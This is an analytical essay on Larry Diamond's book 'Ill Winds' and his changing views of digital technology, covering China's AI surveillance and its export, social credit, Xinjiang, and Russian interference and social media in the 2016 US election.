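# Technology, AI surveillance and China in Larry Diamond's "Ill Winds"

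## The book and how Diamond came to distrust digital technology

*Ill Winds: Saving Democracy from Russian Rage, Chinese Ambition, and American Complacency* is a book by the American political scientist Larry Diamond about the retreat of democracy around the world. Penguin Press published it in June 2019. Diamond is a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, and a founding co-editor of the *Journal of Democracy*. For some four decades he has studied how democracies emerge and fail, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. In 2004 he went to Baghdad to advise the American-led occupation authority on governance.

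Diamond calls the retreat a democratic recession, meaning that democracy stopped spreading around the world and then began to lose ground. He dates its start to 2006, according to Penguin Random House Higher Education's *Larry Diamond Warns of Ill Winds* (2019). Stanford Magazine's *An Existential Moment for Democracy?* (2019) reported that the share of countries that were democracies fell from 62 percent in 2006 to 51 percent by 2017.

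He blames four forces, which he listed for the technology journalist Kara Swisher in Recode's *The wrong US response to Russia and China* (2019). Authoritarian populists have gained ground in Europe and the United States, helped by anger over globalization and by the cynicism that social media promotes. Russia meddles in the politics of democracies to confuse and divide them. China, now a superpower, wants to control what the rest of the world says about it. American democracy has become polarized and dysfunctional while its citizens assume it will sustain itself. The subtitle names only three of these forces. In a London talk that the Henry Jackson Society published as *Democracy and the Authoritarian Ill Winds* (2019), Diamond said that a subtitle has no room for more.

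The second half of Diamond's thesis is that only the United States can lead the defence of democracy. In *'It's a Dark Period'* (2019), Karl Vick of *TIME* asked him who would take over if an American president stopped advocating for democracy. Diamond answered that other states would not act decisively unless the US went first, and that "there will not be another leader."

### Technology's place in the book

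Diamond told Recode that the trend turned against democracy after the American invasion of Iraq, the financial crisis and the acceleration of globalization. In his account, digital technology did not start this democratic recession but "greatly deepened" it once authoritarian governments had worked out how to use it. That causal claim is fairly modest, and easy to overlook next to his more alarming phrases about China.

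The structure of *Ill Winds* reflects the same ordering. The book begins with why democracies succeed and fail, then covers the temptations of authoritarian rule and the decline of American democracy. Technology comes in mainly through the chapters "Russia's global assault", "China's stealth offensive" and "Meeting the autocrats' challenge", and through a later one on making the internet safe for democracy. Other chapters cover public faith in democracy, foreign policy and kleptocracy, which is rule by leaders who loot the state. Even the China material is largely about money and influence. In its review, Publishers Weekly picked out Chinese investments and charitable gifts as an emphasis, alongside Russia's manipulation of social media.

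AI has a small part in this, and no chapter title mentions it. In the Recode interview, it comes up in a list of technologies in which China wants to lead, alongside drones, robotics and gene editing. In London, Diamond finished his remarks on China, noted that he had not yet discussed technology or social media, and moved on to American polarisation. For Stanford Magazine he wrote a mock "12-step program" for aspiring autocrats, in which the only digital step is the fifth, stricter control of the internet. The others concern courts, broadcasters, business, the civil service and elections. The reform he pressed hardest for the United States was ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates and a losing candidate's ballots pass to each voter's next choice.

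*Ill Winds* is a book about politics and doesn't offer a theory of AI and politics. Its discussion of technology is more interesting because of its author, since Diamond had spent the previous decade as one of the best-known academic advocates of digital tools for supporters of democracy.

### What he argued in 2010

CIPE, an American organisation that promotes democracy and private enterprise, credits Diamond with coining the term "liberation technology" in 2007. Two years later Stanford launched a research programme of that name at its democracy centre, CDDRL, which he directed at the time. His main statement of the idea is *Liberation Technology* (Diamond 2010), an essay in the July 2010 *Journal of Democracy*. It defines liberation technology as any information and communication technology "that can expand political, social, and economic freedom". In practice he meant computers, the internet,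 mobile phones and services such as Facebook and Twitter.

His reasoning started from how these tools differ from broadcasting. Radio and television send one message from a centre to an audience, so a government can control the message by controlling the transmitter. Digital networks let anyone send as well as receive, and a message can reach thousands of people in moments. A citizen with a phone can report a beating, check a vote count or call a demonstration without going through an editor.

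The essay consists mostly of examples. In 2003 police in Guangzhou detained a young man, Sun Zhigang, for lacking a residence permit, and he was beaten to death in custody. A newspaper exposed the killing, websites and chat rooms spread the story across China, and within months the government announced it would close more than eight hundred detention centres for migrants. In Malaysia, where the ruling coalition dominated print and broadcasting, two journalists put about $9,000 into an online newspaper, *Malaysiakini*, which had about 2.5 million visitors a month by July 2008. In the Philippines in 2001, crowds that gathered by text message helped drive President Joseph Estrada from office. Kenyans built Ushahidi, a tool that put text-message reports of post-election violence on a live map, and activists elsewhere reused it to monitor elections.

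Diamond was more careful with these stories than the label "liberation technology" suggests. In Sun's case, he reported that officials later jailed the editor behind the exposé, then shut down the website of the editor's lawyer and arrested the lawyer too. On Malaysia, where the ruling coalition had lost its two-thirds majority in 2008, he conceded that it was hard to separate the effect of online news from the effects of a better-educated electorate and a blundering government. He also noted that Victorians had hailed the telegraph as an instrument of peace shortly before the bloodiest century in history.

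The essay also contains much of what Diamond would later say about autocrats. He described China's fifty thousand internet police and quarter of a million paid commenters. More than three dozen states were filtering the internet or denying access to it. Dictatorships were sharing techniques and buying surveillance equipment from Western companies such as Nokia-Siemens. He wanted democracies to ban such exports to repressive governments. He also complained of the online "echo chamber", in which like-minded people egg each other on. In iRevolutions' *Is Ushahidi a Liberation Technology?* (2010), one of his doctoral students explained that the Stanford programme existed to study technology "both in terms of liberation and repression".

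Diamond's optimism was about technology's long-term effect, and Iran was a hard case for it. In 2009 protesters there used Twitter, Facebook and text messages to organise huge demonstrations against a presidential election that appeared to have been stolen, and the regime crushed them. Diamond admitted that technology "could not stop bullets and clubs", and that the regime had tortured dissidents for their e-mail passwords. He still predicted that the awareness and organising capacity Iranians had gained from the internet would eventually bring the autocracy down. He later dated the start of the democratic recession to four years before he wrote this, so his hope did not simply reflect a good decade for democracy.

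Between 2010 and 2019 Diamond mostly changed his view of where the danger lies, so it would be unfair to describe him as a naive enthusiast who became disillusioned. In 2010 he called freedom of access the "overriding challenge" because governments were blocking websites. The remedies were software to get round the blocks, better encryption and cheap satellite connections. He saw Western technology companies mainly as allies whom governments should back when dictators demanded their users' data. Access solves much less if the network itself is used to collect evidence against its users, or if the companies that run it profit from setting those users against each other.

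### Three texts before the book

In February 2018, Diamond and Anna Mitchell published an article in *The Atlantic* that added AI to his account of repression. Defense One reprinted it as *China's Surveillance State Should Scare Everyone* (2018). They wrote that the Chinese government was combining cameras, online records and data from private companies into profiles of every citizen, and warned that such methods tend to spread to other authoritarian states.

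In November 2018 the Hoover Institution and the Asia Society, a New York organisation, issued a report on Chinese influence in the United States. Diamond co-chaired the project with Orville Schell of the Asia Society, and explained its purpose to Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* in *Chinese Influence, American Interests*. The report added an account of how China uses its power abroad. Its central idea was sharp power, which is foreign influence that works by means the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Turnbull called "covert, coercive, or corrupting", unlike soft power, the attraction a country exerts openly through its culture or example. Examples of sharp power include pressure on universities and the quiet takeover of Chinese-language newspapers abroad.

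In that interview, Diamond discussed technology mainly as something China steals. He named eight fields, including semiconductors, gene editing and AI, in which he said China had misappropriated American work. He told Kuo that the threat to American democracy was for the moment "more limited, and more potential" than the threat to Australia and New Zealand, and he asked readers to distinguish the Communist Party from the Chinese people. In an interview with War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign affairs, he said the aim was to raise concern and avoid hysteria.

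Diamond (2019) set out the general argument in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, published in January 2019, five months before the book. The essay combined two complaints that people usually made separately. One was about social media companies in democracies, whose way of making money he called "deeply problematic". The other was about authoritarian governments, which were profiting from advances in digital technology, above all AI. He warned that the combination could produce a "postmodern totalitarianism", meaning near-total social control through data and AI, and he used China's surveillance projects as his example. The National Endowment for Democracy (2019) noted that the five-page essay was the overview for a set of four articles on digital repression. The others covered the data economy behind social media, the abuse of AI and China's monitoring system.

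Digital authoritarianism, the broader term for what worried Diamond, is a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor, manipulate or punish its people. According to the news report *Digital Authoritarianism Is Rising. Here's What That Means*, Freedom House, an American group that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties, used the term for China's mixture of automated surveillance, data collection and strict censorship. Postmodern totalitarianism is the extreme form of digital authoritarianism. A government that blocks a few opposition websites is also practising digital authoritarianism, though it is far from having total control.

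### Why he changed his mind

Diamond came to distrust digital technology partly because autocrats got better at using it. He told Recode that he had founded the Stanford programme to study "very exhilarating uses of technology", including the Arab Spring protests, and that authoritarian regimes had since been "figuring out the code" and turning the same tools into instruments of surveillance and repression. He added that China had both the tools and the understanding, and was willing to share them. This part of his later view goes back the furthest. In 2010 he had described a race between democrats and dictators to master the technology, and by 2019 he thought the dictators had made up a lot of ground.

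His complaint about social media companies is newer. Platforms, which are company services such as Facebook and YouTube that host and rank what users post, earn their money from advertising. The longer people stay, the more advertisements they see, and outrage keeps them there. "The revenue logic of Facebook is not consistent with the interests of democracy," he told Vick. In 2010 he had attributed the echo chamber to the number of new outlets. The later explanation gives the companies a motive, and it accounts for damage in countries where no autocrat controls the network. But it is only an argument from incentives. A company can profit from outrage without having caused much of the polarisation that Diamond wants to explain, and how much it did cause would have to be measured.

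AI matters because it changes what a government can do with the information it holds. In 2010 Diamond took some comfort in the fact that there was too much communication online and by phone for the Chinese state to monitor and censor it all, however many police it hired. Eight years later Mitchell and Diamond described software that could match a jaywalker's face to a national identity database, and a state that was only beginning to keep constantly updated records of each citizen's opinions, contacts and shopping. If software can do the reading and matching, the volume of communication no longer hides people and instead gives the state more to record about them. Diamond gave Recode a fuller description, in which iris scans, DNA, financial transactions and online comments feed a single score of political reliability.

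This is the strongest reason to take AI seriously in his argument, even though it gets little space. It is also the part of the argument that relied most on forecasts when he made it. In February 2018, Mitchell and Diamond asked their readers to imagine a society that, they wrote, "may be China in a few years".

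## China's AI surveillance and its export

The society that Mitchell and Diamond asked readers to imagine depends on a series of steps, which Diamond detailed over the next year and a half. The Chinese state collects records on each citizen, from camera footage and purchases to DNA. Companies such as Alibaba, the e-commerce group, and Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, hold many of these records and cannot refuse to hand them over. AI combines the records into a score. People with high scores get faster internet or easier visas, while those with low scores may lose the right to board a train. Once people know this, most censor themselves. Other authoritarian governments then acquire the same tools.

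Some of these steps could be real even if others are not. A government can own many cameras without being able to score anyone, and its companies can sell cameras abroad without changing how the buyers govern.

In their 2018 article, Mitchell and Diamond cited an estimate by IHS Markit, a research firm, that China had 176 million surveillance cameras and planned to have 450 million by 2020. They also wrote that a "citizen score", voluntary at the time, would be mandatory by 2020.

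Diamond's best-known line on the subject came a year later, when he told Recode that China is where "George Orwell meets Aldous Huxley". Orwell stands for surveillance and Huxley, in context, for gene editing. Diamond had just said that nobody knew where China's genetic work was heading, and that observers feared its scientists lacked American ethical constraints. The Huxley comparison therefore doesn't support the claim that surveillance controls people.

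### Cameras, voices and blood samples

The evidence is strongest for the first step, the collection of data. Xiao Qiang (2019) assembled much of it in *President Xi's Surveillance State*, published in the same set of articles as Diamond's essay on digital unfreedom. Xiao, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, traced the camera network to a programme called Skynet, which began in 2005. Its successor, Sharp Eyes, followed in 2015 and aimed to cover every public space of certain types by 2020 and to let officials check footage from anywhere in the country against a database.

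Xiao also gave the figure of 176 million cameras, but he put the plan for 2020 at 626 million, not 450 million. The two targets differ by exactly 176 million, so someone probably mistook 450 million new cameras for the total, or mistook a total of 450 million for new cameras.

Besides using cameras, the state collected voice and DNA samples. From 2012 the Ministry of Public Security worked with iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, on software that identifies speakers on phone calls, and by 2015 they had 70,000 voice samples from Anhui province alone. The national DNA database held 54 million records, and official documents suggested a target of 100 million by 2020. According to Xiao, the authorities could demand DNA samples from people not suspected of a crime, including migrant workers and coal miners.

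Diamond's claim that companies cannot refuse the state also has a firm basis. A cybersecurity law that China adopted in 2016 requires internet companies to give investigators information on request and to register users under their real names. But Xiao also cited a description of a "tacit bargain", in which the companies share users' data and regulators leave them room to expand. If that is right, Diamond's picture of reluctant firms under orders is incomplete, because some cooperate when they benefit. That would make the system he describes sturdier, since a state that relied on compulsion alone would have to police the companies as well as the public.

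Joining these records together is harder than collecting them. In January 2020, Diamond wrote in *Breaking Out of the Democratic Slump* that the Chinese model involves "comprehensive surveillance of every citizen". Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, gave a lower figure at a Hoover Institution event that Diamond opened, *Digital Authoritarianism and Strategies to Promote a Democratic Digital Future* (2025). Weber described command centres that first pooled police data within single cities and were starting to do the same for whole provinces. He cited an estimate that the security services could follow about 20 percent of the population in this way, or more than 200 million people. He offered the figure as a sign of how far centralisation had come, and local police may well see people whom the centralised systems miss.

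### The citizen score

The single score was the 2018 article's most striking prediction and the one with the least evidence. Mitchell and Diamond admitted that nobody yet knew which data would count. They repeated speculation that buying nappies might raise a person's score and buying video games might lower it, and suggested that a friend's political post could also lower it. Their main example of a working score was a private product, Alibaba's Sesame Credit app. About 100,000 people had boasted of their high scores on social media, and Alibaba maintained that the app tracked only financial behaviour.

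In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced the government's own plan, a social credit system to cover "the entire society" by 2020. In practice this meant a set of programmes that record how people and firms behave and reward or punish them for it. Xiao reported that by mid-2017 the central platform held about four hundred datasets from more than thirty official bodies. The entries came mainly from government sources, so shopping habits and private messages were not central to the system.

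By mid-2018 the authorities had reportedly barred or limited more than 11 million people from buying airline tickets and 4.25 million from buying high-speed rail tickets. Xiao attributed this to poor social credit scores, but the offences he listed were unpaid taxes, debts and traffic fines. A government can punish those with an ordinary blacklist, without using an algorithm to assess anyone's friends or opinions. The blacklists were bad even without AI, because people might not learn that they were on one and had no easy way to appeal.

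The deadline then passed without the score being introduced. The China Project's *Our future tech dystopia begins in China* (November 2020), a review of a book by the German journalist Kai Strittmatter, still described social credit as a pilot scheme in several dozen cities. In one of them, Rongcheng, Strittmatter heard an enthusiastic account of residents filming each other's misdemeanours. That is unpleasant, but it is closer to a neighbourhood watch than to a system that tracks everyone's purchases. Diamond kept social credit near the centre of his case throughout 2019, but did not mention it when he opened the Hoover Institution event in 2025.

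The Covid pandemic, which Mitchell and Diamond had not foreseen, led China to build a system much closer to their prediction. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes this system, the Health Code, which the Chinese government ran with the help of companies including Alibaba. It gave each person a colour that could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter a public place or even leave home. In 2022, when depositors in Henan province tried to travel to protest about a scandal at rural banks, local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them.

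Private companies helped the state assign people a status that governed their movements, and officials abused it for political ends. But the colour was supposed to measure the risk of infection and was tied to an emergency. In December 2022, after nationwide protests and amid economic strain, the government announced a sweeping relaxation of its Covid rules. The episode supports Diamond's fear about what such a system would allow, but not his belief that the Communist Party was about to install a permanent score of loyalty.

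### Can the software find dissidents?

For total control, a government would need to know who is going to cause trouble as well as who has already done so. Anastasopoulos, who studies public policy at the University of Georgia, and Lian, a researcher at Harvard, think AI fails at predicting who will cause trouble. They doubt that it can search a whole population for people whom nobody yet has grounds to suspect. They accept that it helps autocrats in other ways, such as confirming the identity of a known suspect, filtering predictable content and sorting leads for human officers.

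Part of their reasoning is arithmetic. Suppose a program scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and classifies 99 percent of people correctly. It will catch nearly all of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only one flag in a thousand will be right. The police can either ignore the flags, which makes the program useless, or follow them up and antagonize many innocent people.

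A regime can set the program to flag fewer people, but then it will miss more real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that no amount of computing power will remove it. They even call the perfect police state "mathematically out of reach", which seems too strong. At 99.99 percent accuracy, the same program would flag about 100 innocent people, and a police force could investigate all of them. A second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, would also cut the 10,000 to about 100. False alarms are a serious problem for the software they describe, but better software would reduce them.

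Their other reasons are harder to answer, because they cast doubt on whether anyone can reach such accuracy in politics. People change their behaviour once they know what the program looks for. They use coded language, leave their phones at home or, as Chinese protesters did in November 2022, hold up blank sheets of paper. Officials distort the data too, since they have reason to hide incidents when Beijing judges them on stability and to invent threats when it urges them to be vigilant. The companies that sell the systems overstate how reliable they are. A program trained on such records may reproduce what officials wanted their superiors to believe, and the leadership has no clean data to check it against.

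The cases Anastasopoulos and Lian give are mixed. They treat the end of China's Covid controls as "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control until people revolt and then abruptly loosens it. But most of that anger was about lockdowns, and the authorities still detained some of the protesters afterwards. In Iran, cameras meant to catch women without headscarves did not stop women from going without them. The regime put down the uprising of January 2026 with live ammunition, and the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand, which is good evidence that surveillance had not replaced violence. In Moscow, facial recognition on the underground identified Nikolay Glukhin after he staged a one-man protest in 2019. He later won his case at the European Court of Human Rights, which makes him an example of resistance, but also of surveillance working.

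Some of the technology may also be less capable than it looks. *Surveillance State* (2022), The Diplomat's interview about a book by the journalists Josh Chin and Liza Lin, calls much of the AI in Chinese surveillance "Potemkin AI", after the Russian statesman who dressed up villages to impress Catherine the Great. For instance, Chinese state media run many stories about facial recognition reuniting lost children with their parents, and some of these turn out to be exaggerated.

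Exaggerating the reach of surveillance can still serve the regime, because Diamond's step from surveillance to self-censorship requires only that people believe the state is watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that this belief keeps many people quiet. They call it the panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is looking. In their view the bluff is fragile, since people who see the system make mistakes are no longer in awe of it. Chin gave some support for this when he spoke to the *Made in China Journal* about *Surveillance State*. He said that few of the people he and Lin had interviewed in rich cities thought much about privacy until officials used tracking tools to enforce the Shanghai lockdown of 2022. Objections to facial recognition then grew, and the government drafted rules to restrict it. A state with the near-total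 control that Diamond feared would have had less reason to respond.

### Xinjiang

The argument from false alarms holds only if punishing innocent people harms a regime. In Xinjiang, the western region home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, the Chinese government has acted as if doing so harms it very little.

In September 2016, officials in Xinjiang began requiring passport applicants to provide a blood sample, fingerprints, a voice recording and a three-dimensional image. Guidelines the next year extended DNA collection to all residents aged 12 to 65, as Xiao reported. The requirement also applied to people who had moved elsewhere in mainland China but remained on Xinjiang's household register. Tahir Hamut, a Uyghur poet and film-maker from Urumqi, was among those who went through this process. *The age of state surveillance*, The China Project's interview with Chin and Lin, describes the facial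 recognition, fingerprinting and blood collection that he and his wife underwent before they escaped.

By 2019 the Chinese government held as many as a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps, according to the review of *Ill Winds* in The New York Times' *Democracy in Crisis* (2019). Strittmatter suggested that software alone had chosen some of the detainees, because police officers "don't check each individual case" (quoted in The China Project). A government willing to lock up people on that scale can use a program that is usually wrong, because the program still supplies names and nobody has to answer for the errors.

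Xinjiang is the strongest evidence for Diamond's view of Chinese surveillance, but the repression there differs from what he and Mitchell described in 2018. They pictured a society in which scores and incentives keep people in line with little visible force, whereas Xinjiang combined the data with camps and guards. It was unclear whether the rest of China would follow. In January 2019, Xiao thought the region's predictive policing might be used nationwide within months. Strittmatter called Xinjiang a testing ground and noted that members of the Communist Youth League around the country already had their phone data uploaded to a system called the "Smart Red Cloud", which tries to predict their ideas and behaviour. But the response to the Shanghai lockdown suggests that the government has to be more careful with the Han Chinese majority than with the Uyghurs.

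Diamond continued to call the whole system totalitarian. In his interview with Vick about the book, he described Xi Jinping's surveillance state as more repressive "than anything we've seen since Mao". Mao, however, ran a harsher system without computers. Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, also argues that totalitarianism has returned to China, in Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026). His latest book is subtitled *How Reform Revived Totalitarianism*. On that reading, AI strengthens a dictatorship whose character comes from the party, and "postmodern" may be the less useful half of Diamond's phrase.

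### Selling the tools

China's tools have reached other authoritarian regimes, though Mitchell and Diamond gave no example. In 2018 Zimbabwe signed an agreement with the Chinese company CloudWalk for a national facial recognition database and for surveillance systems at airports, railways and bus stations, according to Scharre (2023), an American analyst of military technology. At the Hoover Institution event, Christopher Walker of the National Endowment for Democracy said Venezuela's ruling party had turned a digital identity system from China into an instrument of dictatorship. He also pointed to Huawei, which sells city governments bundles of surveillance equipment under the name "safe cities".

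How much surveillance technology China has sold is less certain. Chin and Lin told The Diplomat that Chinese technology companies claim far wider sales than the two could verify. These companies have an obvious reason to inflate their customer lists, and critics of China who repeat the lists mistakenly take marketing at face value.

The effect on the buyers is even harder to establish. In *China is Exporting its AI Surveillance State*, the economists Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman argue that China's growing ties with developing countries appear to be making those countries less free, contrary to the old hope that trade would make countries freer. They may be right, but governments that intend to crack down are also the most likely to buy surveillance equipment, so if democracy declines after a purchase, the decline may already have been under way.

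Diamond described Zimbabwe's 2018 election as a challenge to an existing autocracy. CloudWalk's cameras could make that autocracy more effective, but they could not have created it. They also would not reproduce the Chinese system as Diamond describes it, in which the ruling party can also draw on the records of giant domestic internet companies and employs a very large security apparatus to act on what it finds.

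During the 2019 Hong Kong protests, Diamond said in the Democracy Works podcast episode *China's threat to democracies around the world* that opinion surveys show people abroad admire China's economic growth but not its repression. A few months later he wrote that China, Russia and Iran "do not offer a compelling alternative" to democracy. These remarks fit a narrower claim about exports, that Chinese companies make repression easier for rulers who already want it, even if those rulers don't adopt China's form of government.

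Technical standards may spread China's approach to surveillance further than its camera exports do. Charles Mok, a former Hong Kong legislator now at Stanford, told the Hoover Institution audience that China has been expanding its role in the bodies that set network standards for some twenty years. It proposes standards with surveillance built in and presents them as protection against crime. It also tries to move the work from open groups of engineers to United Nations agencies, where governments decide. *Surveillance, Security, and Liberal Democracy in the Post-COVID World* likewise describes a Chinese effort, already under way before the pandemic, to influence how surveillance technology is regulated. If Mok is right, a country's network could be built on Chinese assumptions even if the country never chose a Chinese supplier.

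Western companies have also helped censors and police, and Diamond was already complaining about such suppliers in 2010. Xiao recorded that in July 2017 Apple confirmed it would remove prohibited VPN apps, which let users get around Chinese censorship, from its app store in China. Apple was obeying local rules and sold the police nothing, but users lost one of the few ways to avoid the censorship. The most advanced AI chips also come mainly from a handful of firms led by the American company Nvidia, and Anastasopoulos and Lian want democracies to monitor where those chips go.

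The 2025 event marked the publication of Weber's report for the National Endowment for Democracy, *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, which Diamond called "remarkable and invaluable". Weber looked at AI alongside three other technologies. Quantum computers might break today's encryption within five to ten years, allowing the Chinese state to read messages it cannot read now. Headsets and similar devices could be used to infer what people are thinking from signs such as widening pupils. A digital currency from China's central bank could put payment records in one place. Like the citizen score in 2018, these are mostly forecasts about what the technology will permit. Diamond cautioned that quantum and brain-reading devices might be developing at a different pace from AI surveillance.

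Diamond's remarks at the Hoover Institution were firmer on exports than anything he had said in 2019. He said, without giving figures, that the transfer of surveillance technology from China was accelerating, and that the recipients included countries that were still formally democratic and others that used to be. If he is right about the recipients, sales could do the most political damage there, because a government that still faces elections, courts and newspapers can use the equipment against the people who might remove it from office.

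## Russian information warfare and the effects of social media

Diamond sees China as the long-term threat to democracy and Russia as the immediate one. Summarising the book to Diamond, Vick compared Vladimir Putin to a burglar testing doorknobs along a hallway, and said China was quietly building a replacement for the American-led order. In 2016 Russia relied mostly on stolen emails, fake personas and the ordinary features of American social media, so it didn't need advanced technology.

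Diamond's explanation starts with Russia's loss of status. He told Recode that Russians found it hard to fall from being one of the world's two leading powers to "a kind of afterthought", and that Putin badly wanted to escape Western sanctions. One way to do that was to defeat the politicians who would keep the sanctions in place, including Hillary Clinton. Diamond had described a larger ambition in a December 2016 *Atlantic* article, quoted in Democracy Digest's *Russia's threat to liberal democracy*. He wrote that Putin wanted to invert Woodrow Wilson's phrase and "make the world safe for autocracy".

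### The 2016 operation

Two Russian organisations carried out most of the interference in the 2016 US election. One of them, the military intelligence service (GRU), stole emails from the Democratic National Committee and from John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman. WikiLeaks published the committee's emails three days before the party's convention in July. It began releasing Podesta's on 7 October, within an hour of the news that Donald Trump had boasted on tape about groping women.

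The stolen emails reached voters largely through ordinary journalism, so even a voter who never opened Facebook could have heard about them every evening. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies political communication at the University of Pennsylvania, said in PBS's *Why this author says it's highly probable Russian interference swung the 2016 election* that the hackers gave the material to WikiLeaks, the American media took it up, and "we lost track of the fact that it was Russian-sourced".

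The other organisation was the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, which ran social media accounts under fake American identities. In February 2018 the special counsel, Robert Mueller, indicted the agency and thirteen Russians. According to The American Interest (2018), the agency had an estimated 400 workers, but its American operation consisted of those thirteen people and up to 80 others. They bought advertisements, spread false stories and incited real Americans to hold protests. According to the indictment, they aimed to reduce Clinton's vote, support Trump and sow discord.

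The magazine also reported that the campaign reached at least 126 million Facebook users. That was Facebook's estimate of how many people might have had some of the agency's material in their feeds over about two years, including months after the election, though many would have scrolled past it.

Diamond described much the same aims to Recode and added that Russia wanted to challenge the idea that "there is any objective truth". Russia could achieve one of these aims without the others. It could have left Americans angrier and more distrustful even if Clinton had won, and it could have helped Trump without changing what anyone believed about truth. Diamond also said the Russians could try many things at once because they "don't all have to land".

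Some of his details were wrong or went beyond the evidence. He told Recode that the Russians had been inside the voter registration databases of twenty states. The American Interest reported attempts on at least twenty state election systems, but successful break-ins to only two states' voter rolls.

His European examples are also less well supported than they sound. He said "we know" Russia used fake accounts and advertisements in the Brexit campaign, but a British parliamentary committee reported in 2020 that the government had never produced an assessment of Russian interference in the referendum. He also said Marine Le Pen, the French far-right leader, had admitted taking a very large loan from Putin. Her party did borrow about €9 million in 2014, but the lender was a Russian bank. That loan is better documented than any help Russian accounts gave her online.

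### Did Russia decide the election?

Diamond's strongest claim is that Clinton "would almost certainly have won" the presidency without Russian subversion. The New York Times review of the book quoted this claim and attributed the effect to confusion and hardened negative opinions of Clinton. This is plausible, but justifying "almost certainly" requires some idea of how many votes changed as a result.

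Jamieson made a fuller case a year earlier in her book *Cyberwar*. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *In 'Cyberwar,' Jamieson Argues Russians Helped Secure Trump's Victory* reports her conclusion that Russian help was likely crucial, a weaker claim than Diamond's near-certainty. Her argument depends on an electorate that was unusually easy to sway. In *How Russian Hackers and Trolls Exploited U.S. Media in 2016*, Jamieson (2019) wrote that up to one in eight prospective voters were still undecided near election day. The stolen emails gave them fresh reasons to dislike Clinton. One exchange produced headlines about a Clinton aide mocking Catholics, an important group in the closest states.

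The narrow margin helps her case. Trump won the Electoral College by about 78,000 votes in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, out of nearly 14 million cast there. If 39,000 of his voters, suitably spread over the three states, had chosen Clinton instead, she would have been president. That is fewer than three in every thousand voters, and a month of bad headlines could plausibly have moved that many.

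But in an election this close, almost anything could have been decisive. Diamond told Recode that an important reason for Clinton's defeat was the feeling among many rural and suburban voters that the "knowledge elite" looked down on them. Both explanations can be true, since several causes can each be necessary for a narrow result, but the narrow margin can't show that Russia's contribution was one of them.

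The New York Journal of Books' review of *Cyberwar* took the opposite view. Forecasts based on underlying conditions gave Clinton an average of 50.8 percent of the two-party vote, and she won 51.1 percent. The reviewer concluded that the whole campaign, including Russian interference, had moved the vote by about a third of a percentage point. I don't think this settles much, because a third of a point is the net effect, and the emails and the Trump tape could each have had a large effect in opposite directions. A third of a point was also roughly what Clinton needed in the three decisive states.

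Gregory Eady and colleagues tested the effect of the fake accounts in a 2023 article in *Nature Communications*. They surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users several times during 2016 and collected the posts available in those users' feeds. Using Twitter's list of Internet Research Agency accounts, they counted the Russian posts each person could have seen, then checked whether people with more exposure had changed their opinions more between April and October or voted differently.

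One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to posts from Russian accounts, and strong Republicans were exposed to far more than anyone else. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about four of these posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

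This is good evidence against a large effect from the Twitter accounts, since the people who saw most of the posts were already likely to vote for Trump. It can't exclude a small effect, because no survey of 1,500 people would reliably detect a shift of three voters in a thousand. The data also leave out Facebook and Instagram, where the agency put much effort into encouraging Black Americans to stay at home or vote for a minor candidate.

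Above all, the study has no bearing on the leaked emails, which are the more promising part of Diamond's case. Almost everyone who followed the campaign heard about them, so there is no unexposed group for comparison. They also came out around the same time as the Trump tape and the FBI director's letter of 28 October about Clinton's own emails, and nobody has found a convincing way to separate their effects. Diamond's claim could be true, but the evidence doesn't justify "almost certainly".

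### What the platforms reward

Diamond's wider complaint about social media does not depend on Russian interference. Democracy Digest's *Postmodern totalitarianism* quotes the three mechanisms he set out in January 2019. First, people gather in echo chambers, a complaint he had already made in 2010. Second, partisan newspapers and television channels also create echo chambers but usually keep some editorial control over tone and substance, whereas online "anyone can become a publisher". Third, without editors, organised groups such as the Internet Research Agency can target chosen audiences with lies.

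Ronald Deibert, who directs the Citizen Lab research group at the University of Toronto, explained in *Three Painful Truths About Social Media* (2019) how the platforms' business model contributes to this. Platforms use personal data to target advertisements, so they want people to stay longer and reveal more. They offer unpredictable rewards, such as likes and notifications, because these are habit-forming. Emotional and divisive posts hold attention better than careful ones, and falsehoods spread before anyone can check them.

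The companies also have a financial reason not to look too hard for fake users. Deibert noted that Twitter's share price dropped sharply in July 2018, when it emerged that the company was deleting about a million fake accounts a day.

One of Diamond's examples is weaker than it looks. In 2012 Facebook altered the emotional content of more than 689,000 people's feeds without asking them. This was a serious ethical failure, but their own posts shifted in the same direction by only around one word in a thousand.

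There is better evidence that ranking by attention favours anger. Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking algorithm with about 800 users and published the results in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in a feed that showed the newest posts first. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose for them.

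The spread of false stories seems to depend less on algorithmic ranking. In a 2018 study, Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues traced about 126,000 stories on Twitter from 2006 to 2017 and found that people were 70 percent more likely to retweet false stories than true ones. Twitter showed posts in chronological order for most of those years, so much of this sharing happened without algorithmic ranking.

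Echo chambers are the weakest of the three mechanisms. Diamond acknowledged in his essay that social scientists disagreed about whether politics was more polarized online than offline, but he told Recode that Americans had split into "completely different media spheres". An essay from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2023) concluded that very few people are caught in echo chambers. Bruns argues in *Hyperconnectivity, Not Isolation* that they are the wrong problem to worry about. His title suggests that people who meet their opponents online all day may come to dislike them more.

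### Experiments on feeds

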